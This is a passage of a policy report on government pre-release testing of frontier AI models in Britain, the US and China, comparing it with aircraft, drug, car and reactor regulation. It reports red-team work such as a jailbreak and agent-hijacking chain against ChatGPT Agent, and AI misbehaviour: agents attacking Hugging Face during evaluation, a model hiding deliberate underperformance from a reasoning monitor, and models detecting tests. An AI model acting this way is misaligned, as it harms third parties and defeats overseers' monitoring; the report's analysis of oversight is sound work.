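China's system is better at ensuring that models are tested, but the British and American institutes run harder tests of dangerous capabilities. China's testing requirement also applies only once a company offers a service to the public, so it could miss a model used only inside the company, even one that can break into networks.

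Outsiders can read the pass marks for China's AI tests but usually not the results. The CAC publishes lists of filed services without their results, and the measures require officials to keep commercial secrets confidential. The standards can also appear late. The government issued GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025 but did not post the text until the end of June.

### Talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a new dialogue and a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust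 deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Trump and Xi agreed at their summit later that week to set up a channel for these notifications.

When testing came up in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This would be a much smaller step than joint tests or shared access to models. The most promising subject is probably how to contain an agent during a test, because both countries want to prevent escapes and could compare monitoring and network controls without revealing what their best models can do. On 1 September a senior Chinese regulator had warned about models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. In July about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the model-sharing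 website Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its major companies to report serious incidents. He suggested that existing safety institutions could supply the technical staff. CAISI is an obvious candidate on the American side, but developers' reports to it are still voluntary.

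Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's account of the agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) did not include anything on testing. He also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them. The two presidents planned to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

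## What happens to the findings: fixes, release decisions and publication

Chinese regulators can reject a chatbot that fails its assessment, but AISI and CAISI have no such power, so their findings matter only if somebody else acts on them. A developer may fix a specific flaw, strengthen its safeguards generally, or delay or limit a release. The institute or the developer may also publish the findings. There is good evidence that developers have repaired some flaws, but very little that a finding by either institute has changed a release decision.

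### The ChatGPT Agent flaws

The best-documented fix was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked, and in July 2025 the team attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

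The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections prevented attackers from exploiting them. CAISI then bypassed those protections, and its complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had underestimated the problem, while CyberScoop attributed that mistake to OpenAI's engineers.

OpenAI responded quickly, within one business day, but the flaws were in a product that people were already using. OpenAI did not say how long the flaws had been there, whether anyone had exploited them or whether CAISI had checked the repair. Early access had not been enough to catch them before launch, which is a good reason to keep testing products after release.

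The repair time is OpenAI's own claim. CAISI has confirmed only in general terms that its work led to "concrete security improvements", but it referred readers to OpenAI's post, which it probably would not have done if the post were badly wrong.

### Stronger safeguards, and how much stronger

AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and covered safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with reduced safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. The arrangement included retesting. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

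AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. In one group of cases, the product's configuration had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering any moderation. OpenAI did not say how long these repairs took or whether any of the weaknesses remained.

Anthropic published a similar account on the same day, 12 September. CAISI and AISI had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their deployment. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic patched some weaknesses one at a time but restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because a single patch would have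 left the underlying problem in place. This is probably the most important change either company described. Anthropic did not give repair times either.

Both companies had an incentive to present the work as a success. OpenAI relayed AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that anyone developing a new universal attack would now trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban them. In its own post, AISI welcomed the two accounts and referred readers to the companies' websites for the details. The companies therefore chose what went into the accounts that the institutes endorsed. AISI was also one of several testers. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing across three campaigns, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement was due to AISI.

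AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI puts the increase in time at about 40-fold.

The UK government described this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which suggests that one company's product became 40 times harder to break. But AISI did not name the two systems, and they may come from different developers. The institute also found large differences between recent systems from different companies, so the improvement may partly reflect who built each system. The figure also comes from only one test of each. The rise from minutes to hours is surely a real difference between those two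 systems, but it doesn't measure the industry's rate of progress.

AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This is compatible with the improvement, because a safeguard can slow an expert down a great deal without keeping them out. Figures in Raconteur help to explain why. About 1.8 million attempts to misuse 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful results, a success rate of 3.4%. If every attempt had the same chance and was independent of the others, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

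1 − (1 − 0.034)^100 ≈ 0.97

A developer can lower that probability by blocking more attempts or by banning the attacker before the hundredth one. AISI had OpenAI turn off account bans for its tests of the biological safeguards, so a real attacker would have found some of the failures much harder to reach.

Progress has also been uneven. AISI usually found safeguards much easier to break outside biology, and basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

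Expert hours may also become a poorer measure of safeguard strength. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Tools like this could reduce the time an expert needs even if no safeguard has become weaker.

### Who decided to hold back Astra and Mythos Preview?

GPT-6 Astra is the best case for studying a delayed release because OpenAI explained its decisions as it made them. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. It based this on internal evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and responded by expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said in a statement that month that it "will work with relevant government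 agencies" to test the model's capabilities. The future tense suggests that the first slowdown came before those tests.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the classification. Under its internal rules, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delay to parts of the model's development and release, and a plan to give only a small group of testers its most advanced cyber capabilities at first. The evidence came from OpenAI's own assessment:

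- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of browser attacks that AISI and CAISI also use.
- OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

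OpenAI did not credit any government body with the delay or the limits. AISI tested Astra before its release, so its results may have influenced the final safeguards, but the company's own tests seem to have prompted the delay. OpenAI had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview is thinner. In the summary of its evaluation, AISI claimed no part in Anthropic's decision to give the model only to selected organisations, though it may have shared its results with the company earlier. Still, Anthropic presumably knew from its own tests that the model was good at hacking. AISI's results support the restriction regardless of who first argued for it.

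The US government's restriction of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June was the strongest government intervention of the year. But the jailbreak that prompted it reportedly came from Amazon, so the restriction was not clearly a result of government testing. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI.

In a factsheet on the Trends Report, the UK government claimed that AISI's findings help companies to make "risk-aware deployment decisions". This may well be true, but the claim would be more convincing if the government had named a release that changed as a result. On the public evidence, developers' own tests, a security incident and political pressure all explain the 2026 delays better than AISI's or CAISI's findings do.

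A pre-deployment test that doesn't delay a launch hasn't necessarily failed. Ideally, the developer fixes the weakness in time and launches on the planned day. AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI in 2025 made this possible for GPT-5. Judging the institutes by how many launches they delay would reward them for reporting late.

### What the public learns, and when

AISI has published full reports on only some of the models it has tested. It named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. For the next eleven months, no title or summary in AISI's list of publications included the name of a model it had tested, although it was testing the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 during that time. The public learned about those tests from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI has named models more often since November 2025, when it reported on the alignment of three Claude models. In 2026 it published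 cyber results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, among others.

Much of the remaining information is anonymous. The Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 systems, and AISI says it did not intend to compare particular models or developers. Anonymity probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, and it avoids telling attackers which product to choose. But an attacker can find a system vulnerable to a basic public jailbreak by trying the jailbreak on several systems. A hospital choosing a chatbot is less likely to do that, so in such cases anonymity protects the developer more than the public.

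A result that names the model is more useful, even when it is incomplete. For example, a company that uses GPT-5.5 could read that AISI had broken the model's cyber safeguards and could not confirm OpenAI's later fix. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for that test. This is reasonable for checking whether OpenAI enforces its own policy, but the test could miss harmful requests that the policy overlooks.

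Some government findings appear in developers' system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, includes a section on AISI's tests of *monitorability*, which is how well overseers can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. A model can make this harder by reasoning without writing anything down, or by controlling what it writes. AISI measured both abilities:

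| AISI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Human time needed for maths problems that the model solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Samples in which the model followed a rule about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% |

AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra actually does so. It had limited time and could not finish its tests of Astra as an agent. It also warned that it might have overestimated these abilities if Astra had seen some of the test problems in training. AISI also found that the summaries of Astra's reasoning that users receive were often missing, in up to 80% of cases during long simulated cyber attacks. It had planned to rely on such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests.

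This is a good example of disclosure, since the developer published an unwelcome finding along with its limits. The finding was also fairly easy to publish, because OpenAI's tests supported it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for Sol.

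OpenAI and AISI also got opposite results on whether Astra was more prone to unsanctioned attacks than earlier models. Before the launch, OpenAI ran tests inspired by the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI published its finding that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

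Both results can be correct, because the simulations gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. But customers who decided in early September had only the reassuring result. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Readers can see the date of this change in the card's change log.

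AISI has been most open about a failure of its own. It published a technical report on the incident in its July 2026 cyber tests, and OpenAI published a separate account of what its model had done. Readers can check the two accounts for disagreements, which they can't do for most of the 2025 repairs.

### A record that outsiders could check

Suppose AISI reports ten weaknesses to each of two developers. One fixes nine before launch, and the other fixes two. Both can truthfully announce that AISI's testing strengthened their safeguards. If neither the developer nor AISI publishes the number of findings, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed most of the weaknesses or only a few. This secrecy also prevents AISI from proving its value when a developer fixes a serious weakness without disclosing it.

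Some secrecy is necessary, because a description of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. In software security, the established practice is to report a flaw privately and publish it after a repair or an agreed deadline. In 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is that a jailbreak may still work on other companies' models after one company has repaired its own. The method may therefore have to stay secret for longer, but the existence of the weakness, its seriousness and the dates can usually be published.

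The table shows what such a record would contain, filled in as far as possible from OpenAI's account of the two projects in 2025.

| Entry | CAISI: ChatGPT Agent | AISI: biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Released product | Prototypes and released products |
| Number of findings | Two flaws | More than a dozen reports |
| Time to repair | Within one business day | Not stated |
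| Did the institute retest? | Not stated | Yes, in repeated rounds |
| Findings still unrepaired | None | Not stated |
| Effect on release | None; already released | Not stated |

The most important missing entry is how many of AISI's findings OpenAI did not fix. A developer could explain why it left a weakness unfixed, for example because a fix would block too many harmless questions. The institute could publish the number at launch and add details later.

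Outsiders would also need to know the developer's original plan to judge whether the testing affected a release. A developer could give the institute its intended launch date, list of customers and safeguards when testing begins, and the institute could publish them after the launch together with any changes. If the developer had planned to release a model to everyone on 1 March, the institute reported a serious weakness on 24 February, and the developer then gave the model to only 50 companies on 20 March, readers would have reason to suspect that the report changed the plan. They still couldn't be certain, since the developer might have found the same weakness itself or been short of computing power. The developer would have to state which evidence changed its plan, and the institute would have to be free to disagree in public.

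## How governments test aircraft, drugs, cars and reactors

Governments have overseen the testing of other dangerous products for decades, and they can keep many of them off the market. Aircraft makers, drug companies, carmakers and reactor designers produce most of the evidence, and officials check it. The systems differ in who runs the tests, who sees the raw data, who pays, how long the process takes and who can block the product.

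### Aircraft: the regulator relies on the manufacturer's staff

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. The FAA's *How it Works* describes seven phases, from a first briefing on the proposed aircraft to certificates for its design and production. The agency reviews the design and the manufacturer's methods for showing that it is safe, and ground and flight tests follow. The FAA says that certifying a new type takes five to nine years, and a changed version of an existing type usually takes three to five. The European regulator, EASA, has a standard period of five years for large aircraft, which it can extend, according to its *Aircraft certification*.

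The FAA has just over 1,300 specialists to oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. It therefore delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the company pays their wages. These employees know the aircraft well and can see internal data that an FAA official would have to know to ask for, but this helps the agency only if they pass on what they learn. Taxpayers fund the FAA's part of the work, whereas EASA, its European counterpart, charges manufacturers fees.

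The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

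The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes what the FAA had not known:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four delegated employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose it.
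- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated employee agreed.
- In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more control over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

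In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported "undue pressure". But delegation doesn't fully explain the failure, because the FAA's own experts had tested the flight control system, including MCAS, in the air. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still misunderstood the software. Government testers can fly an aircraft themselves and still miss a danger if they don't know which assumptions to check.

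The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and reviewed the MAX as a changed version of it, so reviewers concentrated on the changes. The House committee thought that reviewing the MAX as a new aircraft might have revealed how MCAS affected everything else, but experts interviewed by a separate Transportation Department committee said such a review would have been no more rigorous. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* page called the changes "minor" in April 2020, but the July 2025 version calls them "major". If only new AI models needed a test, developers would have a similar incentive to call a heavily retrained model an update.

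After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires better documentation of safety assessments and more attention to how pilots behave. The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to operate. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in both sets of weeks and gave the task back to Boeing in July 2026. The experiment was sensible, although Boeing had good reason to be careful while it lasted. AI institutes could similarly give some tests to the developer and some to their own staff, then compare the results.

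The next two versions of the MAX took much longer. The FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade. Flight tests before its release had revealed a problem with its engine anti-ice system, as Boeing (2026) acknowledged, and the FAA (2026) required a redesign to prevent the engine inlet from overheating and weakening the structure around it. The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 in October, nine years after its introduction at the Paris air show, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing still did most of the flying, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 test flights.

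Closer supervision has its own weaknesses. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that the agency also plans to speed up certification by reducing the number of exemptions and special conditions, which the FAA says will maintain or increase safety.

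### Drugs: the company runs the trials and the regulator checks the data

Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, initially 60 days. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, while in other countries it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Since 1962, Congress has required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug and to provide "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that it works.

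The 2026 US review of models with advanced cyber capabilities is closer to the 1938 rule, because a developer can release its model once the 30 days are over. It is weaker than that rule, however, because the order does not let officials block a release even if they object in time.

Drug companies design and pay for the trials, and doctors at hospitals and clinics usually carry them out. But the FDA receives the results for individual patients as well as the averages, so its statisticians can redo the analysis. Its inspectors can also visit the trial sites. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable right to see the records of a developer's own tests.

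Since 1992 companies have also paid for much of the FDA's review. An application with clinical data cost more than $4 million in fiscal 2026. In return, the FDA has agreed to try to decide on most standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting them for review, and on most priority applications within six. If it takes longer, the drug stays off the market until the FDA decides.

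The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became faster. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Safety problems later led companies to withdraw about 3.5% of the drugs approved from 1993 to 2000, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the previous eight years. So few drugs were withdrawn that a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

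The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the study's data. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, so the pattern doesn't prove that rushed decisions caused the problems. Still, it is a reason to watch for a cluster of approvals just before any deadline, including one for AI.

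### Cars: checks after sale or approval before it

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet the crash safety standards and do not need the government's permission to sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some cars from dealers, tests them and can order a recall if they fail. Because it buys the cars as a customer would, manufacturers can't prepare special versions for it.

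European carmakers need approval from a national authority before they can sell a new type of car. They pay for the tests, which a specialist testing organisation runs or witnesses. An approval from one EU country is valid in all the others, so carmakers have a reason to seek out a lenient authority. Since 2020, EU law has required national authorities to test cars already on the market. The European Commission can do its own checks and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

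Emissions are an exception to the American approach. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car. The carmaker runs most of the tests itself, and the EPA repeats some at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

Volkswagen deceived regulators in Europe and North America. Software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the length of the drive, then switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

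The first evidence of Volkswagen's deception came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens that met emissions limits in the laboratory far exceeded them on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a recall, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The researchers were able to find the discrepancy because they didn't need Volkswagen's permission to get the cars, and regulators then got the confession by using their control over access to the market.

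An AI model can likewise behave better when it detects a test than it does for customers, so testers should vary the conditions and compare the results with ordinary use. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to deceive, a model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

### Reactors: permission before construction

A nuclear company in the United States needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and to operate it. It can get these permissions separately or in a single combined licence. The company does the experiments and safety calculations. The NRC's staff review them, ask for more evidence and can run calculations of their own.

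The NRC's standard rate for this work is more than $300 an hour. A 2024 law cut the rate for advanced reactors to less than half that. Hourly fees encourage companies to submit complete applications, because every unclear answer costs them money. But they also make an unfamiliar design more expensive to review than a conventional one, even if the unfamiliar design is safer, and they give the regulator no financial reason to hurry.

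Reactor reviews have been slow. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016. The NRC finished the technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in early 2023. It covered only the design, so a customer would still have needed a licence to build the reactor at a particular site.

In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set a limit of 18 months for decisions on building and operating new reactors, and to cap the hourly fees it can recover. Supporters argue that long reviews keep safe reactors from replacing more polluting power stations. Critics worry that reviewers will accept weak evidence to meet the limit. The NRC completed its safety review for TerraPower's construction permit in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application. This shows that a faster review is possible, but the reactor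 has no operating record yet that could show whether the reviewers missed anything.

The most useful idea for AI is to start checks early. A reactor is not dangerous until it has fuel, but correcting a bad design after construction is expensive. AI can cause harm while it is still being tested. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

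### What carries over to AI

Stein and Dunlop (2023), in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale*, take the FDA as a model for overseeing advanced AI. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their models are safe, and regulators would examine the evidence at several stages. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more sceptical. In *An FDA for AI?*, they argue that the product is hard to define, that nobody can yet put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, and that several companies may share responsibility for one system. They still think approval could become more workable with better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation.

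The biggest obstacle is the lack of settled standards. A carmaker knows the emission limit before it designs an engine, but AI testers have no agreed score above which a model is too dangerous to release. They are also still finding faults in their tests. A regulator with the power to block a model would have to defend its threshold to a company that could lose a lot of money.

A drug company also sells the same molecule it tested, while an AI developer can change a model's training, instructions or tools every week. The difference from aircraft is smaller, because their designs can also change during review. MCAS changed while the 737 MAX was under review, and the people approving the manual didn't know. The lesson from aviation is that a company should have to report changes and let the regulator decide which ones matter.

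Engineers also know many of the ways an aircraft can fail, such as metal fatigue and icing, because they have investigated decades of accidents. AI testers have a much shorter record to learn from. The older industries have the same problem when they add something new, such as the MCAS software.

Finding enough time for testing is harder. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, while the FDA may take ten months to review a standard drug. If an AI regulator took that long, open-weight models might well have caught up with the model under review by the time it decided, since AISI has estimated that they lag by four to seven months in cyber skills. The delay would still prevent some harm, but less than delaying a drug that nobody else can make.

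AI testing could adopt several features of the older systems that don't depend on settled standards or long reviews. Governments could require developers to disclose alarming internal results, such as those Boeing did not disclose. Institutes could get the raw records behind a developer's claims, as the FDA does. They could also test models through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer, much as the American car safety agency buys cars from dealers. This would show whether customers get the same safeguards that testers saw, though institutes would still need the developer's help to test models with reduced safeguards.

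| System | Who runs the tests? | Who sees the raw data? | Who pays? | How long does it take? | Who can stop the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, US | Mostly the manufacturer; FAA pilots fly some tests | The manufacturer and its delegated staff; the FAA sees what they submit or it requests | The manufacturer for tests; taxpayers for the FAA | 5–9 years for a new type, usually 3–5 for a changed one | FAA, before and after sale |
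| Drugs, US | The drug company, through doctors and clinics | The company and the FDA, including results for individual patients | The company, including review fees | Years of trials, then a target of about 6–10 months for review | FDA, before and after sale |
| Car safety, US | The manufacturer; the government tests a sample after sale | The manufacturer; the government for its own tests | The manufacturer for its tests; taxpayers for later checks | No approval period | The safety agency, through recalls after sale |
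| Car emissions, US | Mostly the manufacturer; the EPA repeats some tests | The manufacturer; the EPA for its own tests and what it requests | The manufacturer, including fees | Before each model year | EPA, before and after sale |
| Cars, Europe | Testing organisations, or the manufacturer with a witness | The manufacturer and the testing organisation; authorities on request | The manufacturer for approval; mostly public money for later checks | Usually months | National authorities before sale; they and the Commission after it |
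| Reactors, US | The applicant; the NRC can check with its own calculations | The applicant; the NRC through submissions and inspections | The applicant, including hourly fees | Often several years; 18-month limit ordered in 2025 | NRC, before construction and during operation |
| AI, Britain and US | The developer; AISI and CAISI add their own tests | The developer; the institutes for their own tests and what it shares | The developer for its tests; taxpayers for the institutes | Days or weeks; up to 30 days in the US cyber review | The developer; neither institute can, though the US government restricted two models through export controls |

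## Whether access should be compulsory and able to delay a release

Neither AISI nor CAISI can block the release of an AI model, whereas regulators can keep an unsafe aircraft or drug off the market. Some developers now want a law on testing too. They disagree about what should happen if a model does badly in testing or the testers run out of time, and the four main options differ on these two points.

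| Option | If testers find a serious danger | If testers run out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The developer decides what to do | The developer can release the model |
| Compulsory access, no power over release | The developer decides, but may have to publish the finding and its response | The developer can release the model |
| Compulsory access with a time-limited delay | The release waits for a fixed period | The developer can release the model when the period ends, unless the law allows an extension |
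| Approval before release | The developer has to fix the problem first | The developer has to wait |

### Voluntary access

In a UK government statement, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the voluntary approach as working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment tests under this approach with finding dozens of weaknesses. Developers have also lent the institutes engineers and prototypes, and a law could not easily replace that help.

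The obvious objection to voluntary access is that a company can stop providing it. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). A company may also give less access than it sincerely promised. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

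Defenders of the voluntary system reply that compulsion would make companies do only what their lawyers advise. That could happen, but drug companies have to submit their data and still talk to the regulator because they want its approval. The risk is greater if the law compels access but offers developers nothing in return.

### Compulsory access without a power to block

OpenAI proposed a law of this kind in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, goes through it clause by clause. CAISI would get a permanent legal basis and, once it had enough staff, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Its role would be "to conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed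 its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

This prevents a single government office from becoming the censor of a new technology, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. It also suits a young science, because a faulty test could embarrass a company but not keep its product off the market.

Khan's main objection is that publicity and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe. She also points out that the deadline makes the duty weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can evaluate two models at a time and three developers each submit one in the same week, the third model could go on sale untested. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to keep up or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

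She also worries about capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies it tests, and whoever writes the test largely decides what counts as dangerous. She proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and leaving the final wording to CAISI. She also questions OpenAI's plan for private assessors, because they would depend on the companies for their fees and the government could assess the roughly five frontier developers itself.

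Compulsory access could also increase the risk of leaks, because a developer could no longer turn away a tester with poor security. A law could reduce this risk by requiring an institute to have a special reason for demanding a copy of the weights.

### A delay with a time limit

A short delay gives the developer time to repair a weakness and other organisations time to prepare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the general case for delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He opposes a full pause but wants the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wants the US government to be able to temporarily halt development of advanced systems.

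Under such a law, testers who found a universal jailbreak might be able to delay a release for 30 days, and for another 30 if the developer had not fixed it. They would have to tell the developer what was wrong, which the US government did not do in any detail when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

Critics of slow reviews fear that every release would take the full period. A law could prevent this by letting a model go ahead unless testers recorded a specific danger. The harder question is what should happen if the danger remains when the period ends. A stubborn company could simply wait out the delay unless the law continued to forbid the release, which would turn a power to delay into a power to block.

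### Approval before release

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 is closer to an approval system. Khan compares it to the American system for aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI development.

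In its letter to the Senate, the coalition asked for a law to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". It did not explicitly ask for approval before release, but a binding standard for unreleased models would have little force unless someone could hold back a model that failed it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models". Anthropic's financial thresholds would exempt most small companies, which partly addresses this objection, but they would also exempt a small company that published the weights of a dangerous model. A threshold based on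 measured abilities would cover such a company, but somebody would then have to test small developers' models too.

Open weights are the best argument for requiring approval before release, because nobody can recall them once they are published. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in British policy. But open weights are also the hardest case for approval, because an American or British law cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights in China.

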